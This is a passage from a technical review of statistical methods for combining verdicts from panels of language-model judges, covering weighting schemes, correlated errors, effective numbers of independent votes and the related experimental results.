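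### Label-free weights on real panels

Ai and colleagues tested several label-free methods on panels of four language models. Their most successful one searches for the accuracies that best reproduce the observed agreement between every pair of judges. With $K$ options and mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones, two independent judges agree with probability

$$p_ip_j + \frac{(1-p_i)(1-p_j)}{K-1}$$

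The method then puts the fitted accuracies into the log-odds formula. It requires only the judges' verdicts on a large set of items, without labels. The fitting took about ten seconds on a laptop.

They also revised "surprisingly popular" voting, which Prelec and colleagues proposed in 2017 for questions that most people get wrong. Under the original rule, people give their own answer and predict what others will say, and the answer that is more common than predicted wins. For example, many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered, so Harrisburg gets more votes than the group predicted.

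Ai and colleagues didn't ask the models for predictions. They calculated, from past verdicts, how often one judge picks an option when another judge has picked it. On a two-way question, if each judge uses the two verdicts equally often, both the original rule and the revised one reduce to weighted votes:

$$\text{surprisingly popular: } w_i = 1 - \bar m_i, \qquad \text{inverse surprisingly popular: } w_i = 1 + \bar m_i$$

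Here $\bar m_i$ is judge $i$'s average product with the other judges. In the running example it is 0.24 for the 90% judge, 0.20 for the 70% judge and 0.12 for the 60% judge. The original rule therefore gives the best judge the least weight. This makes sense if agreement reflects a popular misconception, but is harmful if it reflects competence. Ai and colleagues argue that language models have less of the systematic bias that the original rule was designed to correct, so the inverse rule adjusts the weights in the opposite direction.

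The inverse rule is a mild correction, though. If the judges' products are positive, its weights all lie between 1 and 2, so any two judges in a panel of three can still outvote the third. In a panel of four, the rule only settles two-two ties, but this can improve accuracy considerably. In a simulation with judges who were 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% accurate, it raised the panel's accuracy from 85.1% to 90.5%, compared with 91.4% for the best possible weights.

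The real tests used 16 panels, each with one GPT, one Qwen, one Llama and one Phi model, in either a stronger or a weaker version. UltraFeedback consists of 56,380 pairs of responses, and the models had to pick the better one. The other two datasets test answering rather than judging. MMLU supplied 109,820 multiple-choice questions, and ARMMAN supplied 11,785 records from which the models predicted whether a mother in India would listen to her next recorded health message. Averaged over the 16 panels, accuracy changed by these amounts relative to an equal vote:

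| Method | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds weights from fitted accuracies | +2.4 points | +2.0 | +5.4 |
| Dawid and Skene | +1.6 | +1.0 | +2.1 |
| Inverse surprisingly popular | +1.6 | +1.1 | +2.6 |
| Surprisingly popular | +1.5 | −2.3 | −2.7 |

The original rule lost to the equal vote on all 16 MMLU panels and on 12 of the 16 ARMMAN panels, but it won on 15 of the 16 UltraFeedback panels. In 15 of those panels it also scored within 0.11 points of its inverse, which is odd given their opposite weights. Position bias probably explains this. Both rules compare the votes for an option with how often the judges usually choose it, so both correct for a judge that favours option A, while an equal vote does not. Some of the weaker models had a strong position bias. On ARMMAN, GPT-3.5 chose option A 76% of the time and the smallest Qwen model chose it 21% of the time.

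Fitted accuracies helped less when all four models were strong. They raised the panel's accuracy from 72.2% to 73.7% on UltraFeedback, from 89.3% to 90.4% on MMLU and from 85.2% to 85.8% on ARMMAN. The best single model scored 73.1%, 91.0% and 85.3%, so the panel beat it by about half a point on UltraFeedback and ARMMAN but did worse on MMLU.

The gain was largest when a panel combined one strong model with three weak ones. On ARMMAN, a panel of Phi-4 and the weaker GPT, Qwen and Llama models was right 70.1% of the time with equal votes and 84.3% with fitted accuracies. The method scored the same 84.30% in all four panels that included both GPT-3.5 and Phi-4, which suggests that it identified Phi-4 as the strong judge and followed its verdict every time. Dawid and Skene's method reached only 71.2% on the first panel. A variant that used the inverse rule's verdicts as provisional labels scored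 68.5%, below the equal vote.

The same method can give the deciding vote to the wrong judge. Another ARMMAN panel included the larger Qwen model, which is right about 85% of the time by itself, but the fitted weights scored 74.48%, slightly worse than an equal vote. The method got the same score in two other panels, and the only models in all three were GPT-3.5 and Phi-4-mini, so one of those two probably had the deciding vote. The builder could not have told from the unlabelled data which of these panels had gone wrong.

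Adding weaker judges can lower the combined score when the weights have to be estimated. When Ai and colleagues combined all eight models, the fitted weights scored 72.4% on UltraFeedback, 88.5% on MMLU and 85.1% on ARMMAN. These scores beat an equal vote of the eight but were lower than those of the four strong models alone, a loss that perfect weights would have avoided.

Weights fitted without reference labels also fail to correct most shared mistakes. On 13,886 MMLU questions where at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong answer, the vote using these weights was right 24.8% of the time, compared with 17.2% for the equal vote.

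### Adding a model that reads the item

The methods so far use only the judges' verdicts. *SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2025) adds a small language model, GPT-2, that takes the item itself as input and estimates the probability that the correct label is "yes". Each judge also has an estimated sensitivity and specificity. Training adjusts all these estimates so that together they predict the judges' actual verdicts. The method then combines GPT-2's estimate with the judges' votes by Bayes' rule. In the most flexible version, a judge's sensitivity and specificity can vary from item to item.

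Training also penalises large values of J. Without the penalty, a judge that reports extreme probabilities tends to get too much influence, whether or not it is accurate. The learned values of J still reflected ability fairly well, correlating at 0.70 to 0.90 with the judges' true accuracy.

Sun and colleagues tested eight to ten judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three tasks: spotting invented facts in dialogue (HaluEval), recognising true answers (TruthfulQA) and predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred (Chatbot Arena).

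| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal vote | 76.2% | 67.5% | 63.9% |
| Dawid and Skene | 76.8% | 67.8% | 64.7% |
| SkillAggregation, flexible version | 81.1% | 68.8% | 64.4% |
| Best single judge | 76.6% | 69.8% | 64.7% |

SkillAggregation beat the equal vote by 4.9, 1.3 and 0.5 points, but it beat the best single judge only on HaluEval. More than half of the HaluEval gain had little to do with weighting, because GPT-2 alone, trained to imitate the equal vote, scored 78.8%, 2.6 points higher than the equal vote itself. GPT-2 may have learned patterns in the wording of the invented answers, which would help only on items written in the same way. With five judges of about 70 billion parameters, the gains over an equal vote were 4.0, 0.9 and 0.1 points.

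On Chatbot Arena, correcting position bias directly worked better than any weighting. When Sun and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the judgments, the equal vote rose from 63.9% to 66.3%, and the advantage of Dawid and Skene's method over the equal vote shrank from 0.8 points to 0.1. This supports the view that label-free weighting works partly by correcting for biased judges. Showing both orders doubles the number of calls to the judges but requires no statistical model of their errors.

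SkillAggregation learns its weights without labels, but Sun and colleagues used 250 labelled items to choose the training settings and a few labelled examples to remove judges near or below chance. A builder with 250 labels could also measure each judge's accuracy directly, with a standard error of about three percentage points, but the experiment didn't compare the method with this approach. The method also needs several thousand unlabelled items. With only 1,000, it did not reliably beat an equal vote on TruthfulQA or Chatbot Arena.

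### A few labels and many verdicts

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for estimating weights from agreement. Its system, Weaver, combines the scores of 33 open judges and reward models to pick the best of 100 answers that Llama 3.3 70B wrote to each question. The accuracies of these judges and reward models could differ by around 30 points on a single dataset.

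Weaver rescales each score to run from 0 to 1, then turns it into a pass or a fail. It drops judges that give nearly the same verdict every time, because they add noise and make the estimates unstable. It uses a small labelled sample, about 1% of the questions, to estimate the share of correct answers and set the cut-off for a pass. It then searches for the sensitivities and specificities that best match how often each judge passes an answer and how often each pair of judges agrees. Finally, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each answer is correct, and picks the most probable one.

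Weaver picked a correct answer more often than an equal average of the judges' scores did, by 2.4 to 10.1 percentage points depending on the dataset and the set of judges. The largest gain was on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Averaged over four datasets, Weaver was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 68.4% for Llama's first answer and 72.2% for the most common of its 100 answers.

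Agreement was also far more useful than the same few labels alone. Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 1% of the data, and it picked a correct answer 55.9% of the time on GPQA Diamond and 72.1% on MMLU Pro. Weaver scored 72.1% and 90.2%. A handful of labeled questions is too little data for a regression on 33 judges, whereas the pairwise agreement rates use every answer.

However, much of Weaver's success depends on how the scores are prepared. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues dropped judges with extreme pass rates, average accuracy rose from 79.4% to 85.2%, and accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 52.0% to 72.7%. In another test, a fixed cut-off of 0.5 gave 79.0% accuracy, compared with 84.5% when 1% of the data was labelled and 87.5% when 5% was. Weaver's advantage over equal averaging can't be credited to the weights alone, because the equal average included judges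 that Weaver would have dropped.

The setting also suited the method. The average correlation between two judges' scores was only about 0.03, so for most pairs, shared errors had little chance to distort the formula's results. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had already excluded reward models that did no better than chance on the benchmarks' training questions, which protected the assumption that most judges beat chance. Each labelled question had a known answer, so one label was enough to mark all 100 responses to it, whereas a builder grading essays would have to pay for each label separately.

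### Letting the models judge each other

Weights can also come from the models' judgments of each other. In peer ranking, each model answers some questions and judges the others' answers. All judges' votes count equally at first. Models whose answers score well then get more voting power, which changes the scores, and the process repeats until the ranking settles. Peer ranking needs no labels, but it assumes that a model that writes good answers is a good judge. Sun and colleagues note that one earlier scheme also requires every judge to assess all the others.

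Experiments by Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!*, give reason to doubt that assumption. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered each question and then scored all four answers, including their own. Using one judge at a time to select the best answer gives a measure of judging ability that can be set beside answering ability. These are the results on MATH, a set of competition problems:

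| Model | Right when answering | Right when choosing among the four answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.3% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 59.8% | 61.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.3% | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.5% | 66.4% |

Mistral was by far the worst at solving the problems but chose among the answers about as well as Qwen2.5, the best solver. Llama was the best judge. Weighting each model's vote by the quality of its own answers would have heavily favoured Qwen2.5 over both Mistral and Llama. On average over the study's four datasets, Llama was also the best judge, although Qwen2.5 gave the best answers.

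Chen and colleagues weighted the judges' scores using Dawid and Skene's method instead of the models' ranking, so a judge's influence depended on how its scores related to the other judges' scores. Averaged over the four datasets, this method selected a good answer 67.8% of the time, compared with 67.4% for an equal average and 66.4% for Llama judging alone. Most of the improvement came on MATH, where the weights added 1.5 points. On AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow open-ended instructions, the weights lowered the result by 0.2 points.

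## Counting the independent votes in a panel

A builder who has reference labels can test whether the judges err independently. The builder counts how often two judges are wrong on the same items, compares that count with the one expected from independent judges, and converts the result into an equivalent number of independent votes.

### Error correlation

Suppose two judges are wrong on shares $e_1$ and $e_2$ of the items, and both are wrong on a share $e_{12}$. Their error correlation is

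$$r = \frac{e_{12} - e_1e_2}{\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}}$$

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two judges' lists of ones and zeros, in which 1 marks a mistake. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if the judges are wrong on exactly the same items.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, rearrange the formula to find how often two models accept the same false claim. The same arithmetic works for any kind of mistake:

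$$e_{12} = e_1e_2 + r\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Two judges at 60% accuracy are both wrong on 16% of items if their errors are independent, and on 25% if $r$ is 0.391. Even a small correlation can matter, since the two weak judges that made the label-free formula go wrong were both wrong on 19% of items, which is an error correlation of only 0.125.

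When judges differ in ability, a moderate correlation between their errors can mean that the errors overlap as much as possible. Suppose a strong judge is wrong on 10% of items and a weak one is wrong on 40%. They can both be wrong on at most 10% of items, which happens when the weak judge repeats all of the strong judge's mistakes. Their error correlation is then 0.41, the highest value these error rates allow. The weak judge would never correct the strong one, yet 0.41 is no higher than the correlation between many pairs of equally good judges. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also divide each correlation by the highest value the error rates allow.

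### The effective-votes formula

If $k$ judges have the same error rate and every pair has the same error correlation $r$, the variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\bigl[1 + (k-1)r\bigr]$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one judge's error. The average of $n$ independent judges would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges whose average would vary as much as the real panel's:

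$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

The statistician Leslie Kish developed this formula for surveys, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. For a panel, $r$ is the mean error correlation over all pairs of judges. With nine judges and a mean of 0.391, the result is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. As more judges join, the effective number of votes approaches $1/r$, which is 2.56 here.

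| Judges | $r$ = 0.1 | $r$ = 0.391 | $r$ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.68 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 1.95 | 1.32 |
| 9 | 5.00 | 2.18 | 1.36 |
| 20 | 6.90 | 2.37 | 1.40 |
| No limit | 10.00 | 2.56 | 1.43 |

The formula describes how much an average varies. According to the appendix to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), it is an exact ratio of variances for raw errors only if the judges' errors have equal variance, so it is an approximation for a panel of unequal judges.

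The effective number of votes also doesn't determine the accuracy of the best possible rule. Suppose a panel has one judge at 90% and eight identical copies of a judge at 60%, whose errors are independent of the strong judge's. The mean error correlation is 0.78 and the panel has 1.25 effective votes, but following the strong judge alone gives the right verdict 90% of the time. Two independent judges at 60% have 2 effective votes, but no rule for combining their verdicts is right more than 60% of the time.

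The correlation in the formula has to be between the judges' errors. *RoPoLL* (2026) instead applies the formula's limit to the correlation between 13 judges' scores. The mean correlation was 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third, which gives ceilings of about 2.0 and 1.4 independent judges. But good judges' scores correlate partly because they give the same good outputs high scores. Two perfect judges would have a score correlation of 1, so the formula would count them as one vote even though neither makes any errors.

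### Nine judges on four datasets

The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* consisted of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Their main task was natural language inference, tested on three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two statements and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common answer served as the reference. Each dataset supplied 1,000 items, drawn equally from the thirds with low, moderate and high disagreement among the people labelling them. The panel also judged 1,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, which is closer to the usual work of AI judges.

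The study simulated a panel whose judges were as able as the real ones but made their mistakes independently. It first measured how often each judge gave each verdict for each correct label, separately for the three levels of human disagreement. It then drew each judge's verdict independently at random from those frequencies and took the majority. It repeated this 10,000 times per item to calculate the panel's accuracy.

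| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid and Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
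| Votes weighted by error correlations | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

The majority vote scored 7 to 22 points below the simulated panel. It beat the best single judge only on MNLI, by two items in a thousand, and scored 2.5 to 6.5 points below that judge on the other datasets.

Unanimous agreement among the nine judges was also weaker evidence than it looks. They were unanimous on 319 of the MNLI items and wrong on 29 of those (9.1%). Independent judges of the same ability would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts. A builder who accepts unanimous verdicts unchecked and sends only split votes to a person would miss these mistakes.

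Rewording the prompt, reordering the labels or raising the temperature hardly changed the number of effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step gave slightly worse results, with 1.94 effective votes and 69.2% accuracy. The estimate of effective votes became stable with about 200 to 300 labelled items, so a builder who has enough labels to measure each judge's accuracy can usually measure the panel's error correlation too.

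Some of the correlation may come from wrong reference labels, which count against every judge that gives the correct verdict. If the judges were right 80% of the time on a two-way task, with independent errors, but 10% of the labels were wrong, their measured error correlation would be 0.17. On 51 MNLI items, all nine judges disagreed with the reference label, and on 22 of these, fewer than half of the hundred people had chosen that label. But wrong labels can't explain most of the result, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

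### What the comparison of voting rules shows

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* concludes that better aggregation cannot solve the problem because the judges' votes contain too little independent information. Neither Dawid and Skene's method nor accuracy weights closed more than 11% of the gap to the simulated panel on any dataset. Weights based on the error correlations closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel less accurate than an equal vote on AlphaNLI.

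However, the comparison is a weak test of weighting by competence. The study weighted each judge by raw accuracy, which hardly differs from equal voting in any panel, and on MNLI the judges' accuracies ranged only from 64.4% to 71.8%. It didn't test log-odds weights. Following the best judge is also a weighted vote, with all the weight on one judge, and it beat the equal vote by 6.5 points on SNLI. The best possible rule for these judges was therefore right at least 84.2% of the time on SNLI, despite the panel's 2.35 effective votes.

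Finding the best judge requires labels, as the study acknowledges. The study chose the best of nine judges on the same 1,000 items it used to report that judge's accuracy, which slightly inflates the figure. The best judge on one dataset is also not reliably the best on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI and RewardBench, but on MNLI it was right only 68.3% of the time. A builder who chose it from the SNLI results and used it alone on MNLI would have scored 3.7 points lower than an equal vote of all nine.

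Removing any one of six judges also made the majority verdict more accurate on MNLI. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o.

### Shared difficulty and shared bias

Judges can err on the same items for two reasons, and an error correlation doesn't distinguish them. Some items are hard, so every judge is more likely to get them wrong, but on any one of these items the judges' errors are independent. Other items contain something that leads most judges to the same wrong verdict.

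Two imaginary panels show why it matters what causes the judges' errors to correlate. In the first, each judge is right on 95% of easy items and 60% of hard ones, and half of the items are hard. In the second, each judge is right on 83.3% of ordinary items but only 25% of misleading ones, and a tenth of the items are misleading. In both panels, every judge is right 77.5% of the time and every pair of judges has an error correlation of 0.18, so nine judges amount to 3.7 effective votes.

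| Cause of the correlation | Majority of 9 | Majority of 41 | As judges are added without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard items | 86.7% | 95.2% | 100% |
| Misleading items | 89.7% | 90.0% | 90% |

Adding judges keeps improving the first panel, because each judge is right more often than wrong even on hard items, but the second panel stays at about 90%. The effective-votes formula gives both panels the same ceiling, so a builder can't use it alone to decide whether to add judges.

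The human labels in the nine-judge study show roughly how much error correlation comes from item difficulty alone. For comparison with the AI panel, the study drew ten labels per item at random from the distribution of the hundred human labels. The human errors on any given item are therefore independent, and only differences between items can make them correlate. The ten labels amounted to 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, which implies an error correlation between 0.08 and 0.16. The AI judges' correlations on the same datasets were two to five times as high.

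When the study allowed for three levels of human disagreement, difficulty explained 6.8% of the MNLI gap, and with ten levels it explained 13.5%. The rest could be bias or a kind of difficulty that affects models more than people. If an item is easy for people but hard for language models, this method counts the models' mistakes as unexplained.

Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, estimated difficulty from the models' own answers and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Over 27,842 items, the median agreement between models, corrected for chance, was 0.498. Zinner fitted an item-response model, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each item is and how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers. After this adjustment, the median correlation was −0.018. In a newer panel of ten models, a small positive dependence of 0.068 remained between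 families.

The two adjustments probably err in opposite directions. If a misleading phrase fools nearly every model, the item-response model rates that item as very difficult, which removes the shared bias from the residuals. Adjusting for human disagreement leaves in any difficulty that people don't experience, so that difficulty is counted as bias. The true share of bias probably lies between the two results.

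The wrong labels the judges chose are better evidence of bias. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 26 were mistaken for contradictions, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the reference labels. Judges that merely found an item hard should have spread their wrong verdicts over both wrong labels.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that both got wrong. For 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected if wrong answers were random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it happened 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected at random. A tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key would produce this extra agreement, but questions so hard that the models guessed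 evenly would not.

This measure only works with three or more options, because two judges that are both wrong on a pass-or-fail question must have given the same verdict. For pass-or-fail tasks, a builder can instead read a sample of the items that every judge got wrong and look for a common feature, such as length or a confident tone.

### Asking one judge several times

The easiest way to get more votes is to sample the same judge repeatedly. Yang and colleagues did this at temperature 0.7 and measured the correlation between errors across a judge's samples on LLMBar. It was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax judges. At these correlations, five samples are worth 1.02 to 1.05 independent votes from a Qwen3 judge and 1.31 to 1.37 from a MiniMax judge.

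Accuracy therefore rose only slightly. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The total gain is about eight items out of 419, which could easily be luck.

Yang and colleagues also used a formula that converts the correlation into the accuracy of a majority vote. It assumes that each item has its own probability $q$ of receiving a correct verdict, and that $q$ varies between items according to a beta distribution:

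$$q \sim \text{Beta}\bigl(ps,\ (1-p)s\bigr), \qquad s = \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

Here $p$ is the accuracy of a single vote. When $r$ is near 0, $s$ is large and every item has nearly the same $q$. When $r$ is near 1, almost every item has a $q$ close to 0 or 1, so the judge repeats its verdict and asking again adds nothing. If a judge is 80% accurate, the majority of three independent votes would be right 89.6% of the time. This falls to 82.5% with a correlation of 0.4, and to 80.5% with 0.7. At a correlation of 0.4, even unlimited votes would reach only about 85%.

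The usual formula for independent votes was wrong by a median of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM. The corrected formula was wrong by a median of 0.8 and 0.4 points, and always by less than two. Yang and colleagues estimated the correlation from the same votes whose majority they were predicting, so the results show that the corrected formula describes repeated sampling well, but they are weaker evidence of how well it would forecast a new set of items.

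### Mixing models

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, panels of different judges also did worse than independent judges of the same accuracies would have. All the judges used the same prompt, which may be one source of shared errors, but the results from the nine-judge study suggest that changing the wording for every judge makes little difference.

Choosing judges from different companies helps more in some studies than in others. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online products, the mean error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. In the nine-judge study, the difference on MNLI was much smaller, about 0.44 versus 0.39. The three most correlated pairs in that study were all made up of judges from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. When Zinner grouped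 models by the items they failed on, the groups had almost no relation to the models' developers.

A lower error correlation between judges doesn't guarantee fewer shared mistakes, because their individual error rates matter too. Gorbett and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read from a model's internal activations whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both members of a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, it ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of particular models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

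Better models also tend to share more of their errors. In Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The predicted figure rises to about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Being from the same company added only two points. Similarly, in the nine-judge study, a panel of the best judge from each of the seven families had 1.93 effective votes, compared with 2.09 for an average panel of seven. Picking the most accurate judge from each company may therefore give less independence than the variety of companies suggests, though a panel of strong judges can still be more accurate than a more diverse panel of weak ones.

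Shared errors also affect which models get good grades. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading the others, each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. It marked their wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. A panel can't correct this if most of its members would make the same mistake as the model they are grading.

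A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. The 21 configurations in *SynthAVE* amounted to about 2.6 effective votes, hardly more than the nine judges on AlphaNLI, but the 21 together outperformed every individual judge. The AlphaNLI panel scored 2.5 points below its best member. The count roughly indicates how many members are redundant, but the builder still has to compare the panel's verdicts with those of its best judge.

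### Eight AI reviewers of research papers

Most of these experiments use short questions with a fixed set of answers. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei et al., 2026) reports a test on peer review, where judges read whole papers and write about their weaknesses. Up to eight models from different families reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. The test compared the models' scores and comments with those of the human reviewers.

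Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers about as well as other humans did, and Kimi K3 agreed best. Together, the eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. Their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. The 2.4 to 3.0 figure comes from comparing how well each group's scores matched human ratings, so it measures a panel's value more directly than the effective-votes formula does, and the two methods give similar numbers.

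The models also overlooked many of the same problems. All eight reviews combined left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. This measure gives the models no credit for problems that only they noticed, and the human judgments are also fallible, as Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) explains. The results therefore show that the models' opinions differ from people's in a consistent direction, but not who was right about each paper.

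Letting the models read each other's reviews brought their scores closer together but no closer to the human ratings. In a separate experiment, nine models acted as the official who makes the final decision. When they read AI reviews, all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers, compared with 5.8% when they read the human reviews. All nine voted to accept one paper that the conference had rejected after reading its AI reviews, but a majority voted to reject it after reading the human reviews. A builder who wants separate opinions should at least collect each judge's verdict before showing it the others'.

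Wei and colleagues also report six attempts to restore independence, including choosing more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the reviews had missed, and telling the models not to conform. None both made the reviewers' judgments independent and improved the panel's scores.

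## Combining and choosing judges that share errors

When judges share errors, a builder can change either the rule that combines their verdicts or the judges on the panel. A better rule can sometimes correct a mistake that every judge makes, but fitting it takes a lot of data. Choosing different judges is simpler, though the measured gains are small.

### Subtracting a shared bias

Suppose two judges score answers, and both give extra points for length. If $q$ is an answer's quality and $b$ is the bonus for its length, their scores are

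$$A = q + b, \qquad B = 0.5q + b$$

Judge B responds half as strongly to quality as judge A but just as strongly to length. Averaging the scores gives $0.75q + b$, which keeps the whole length bonus. Subtracting one score from the other removes it:

$$2(A - B) = 2(q + b - 0.5q - b) = q$$

For example, suppose a short answer has a quality of 8 and no bonus, and a long one has a quality of 6 and a bonus of 3. Judge A scores them 8 and 9, and judge B scores them 4 and 6. Both judges prefer the worse answer, so no average with positive weights can pick the better one, but the subtraction gives 8 and 6.

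Judge B gets a negative weight even though its scores rise with quality, unlike a judge that is reversed because it is usually wrong. Length accounts for more of B's scores than of A's, so the builder can use B's scores to estimate how much of A's score comes from length.

Real scores also contain random noise, which subtraction increases. Suppose quality and the length bonus each have a variance of 1, each judge's noise has a variance of 0.25, and all are independent. The table shows how much of the variation in quality each combination explains.

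| Combination | Answers of varying length | Answers of equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Average of A and B | 33% | 82% |
| A alone | 44% | 80% |
| 2(A − B) | 33% | 33% |
| 0.67A − 0.33B | 50% | 64% |

The last row has the best possible weights for answers of varying length. The full subtraction does no better than the average, because it doubles the noise of both judges. If the two judges are equally noisy, B's best weight is negative only when the length bonus varies more than the noise does.

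Signed weights therefore depend on the bias staying the same. If later answers all have about the same length, the weights that used to be best explain 64% of the variation in quality, while a plain average explains 82%.

The weights are also hard to estimate from little data. The two judges' scores have a correlation of 0.82, so most labelled answers provide little information about how the judges differ. With 20 labels, the 95% interval for B's weight runs from about −0.77 to 0.10, so the builder can't be sure that the weight should be negative. With 100 labels, it runs from about −0.53 to −0.14. With nine judges, the builder has to estimate 36 pairwise correlations instead of one.

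*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* sets judges' weights from their error correlations, using a method that investors use to offset correlated risks. The weights show this instability, since they helped on RewardBench but hurt on AlphaNLI.

A builder who can measure the suspected bias directly doesn't need a second judge to estimate it. If the bias is toward longer answers, for instance, word count can replace judge B in a regression, and it contains no noise.

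### Treating agreement as evidence

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* applies a model from physics to pass-or-fail verdicts. Physicists use the Ising model for magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. Let $x_i$ be 1 if judge $i$ passes an output and 0 if it fails it. For good outputs, a set of verdicts $x$ has probability

$$P(x \mid \text{good}) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Bigl(\sum_i h_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,x_i x_j\Bigr)$$

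where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The field $h_i$ sets how readily judge $i$ passes a good output when the other verdicts are fixed. A positive coupling $W_{ij}$ makes two judges pass the same outputs more often than their fields alone would imply, and a negative one makes them do so less often. Bad outputs have their own fields $h'_i$ and couplings $W'_{ij}$. Bayes' rule then gives

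$$\ln\frac{P(\text{good} \mid x)}{P(\text{bad} \mid x)} = b_0 + \sum_i (h_i - h'_i)\,x_i + \sum_{i<j} (W_{ij} - W'_{ij})\,x_i x_j$$

If the couplings are the same for good and bad outputs, the last sum is zero and the rule is an ordinary weighted vote. The couplings still matter, because fitting them changes the fields. Two judges that nearly always agree together get the weight of one judge, as they would in logistic regression. Unlike regression, this method learns the weights without labels, like Dawid and Skene's.

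If the couplings depend on the label, agreement between two judges is itself evidence about the output. The rule then weights each pair of passes as well as each single pass, which makes it quadratic. The model also has more parameters to estimate. With six judges, a model that assumes independence has 13 parameters, one with shared couplings has 28, and one with label-dependent couplings has 43.

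The paper gives an example with three judges, two of which are closely related. For one set of votes, a rule that assumes independence gives a probability of 96.8% to a label whose true probability is 3.8%, but those votes occur on only about 0.25% of items. Over all eight possible sets of votes, the independence rule is right 83.8% of the time and the best rule 86.3%. In this example, ignoring dependence distorts the panel's probabilities much more than it reduces its accuracy.

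The paper also proves that if a voting rule assumes judges err independently, its error rate can stay above zero however many judges the builder adds, even if every judge is better than chance. In its example, a moderate majority of judges fail each bad output, while nearly all the judges agree on each good output, usually passing it but sometimes failing it. A rule designed for this pattern can identify good outputs by the near-unanimity, so its error rate falls to zero as the panel grows. The independence rule treats a near-unanimous fail as overwhelming evidence that the output is bad. If half of the outputs are good and nearly all the judges fail a fifth of those, the independence rule's error rate approaches 10%.

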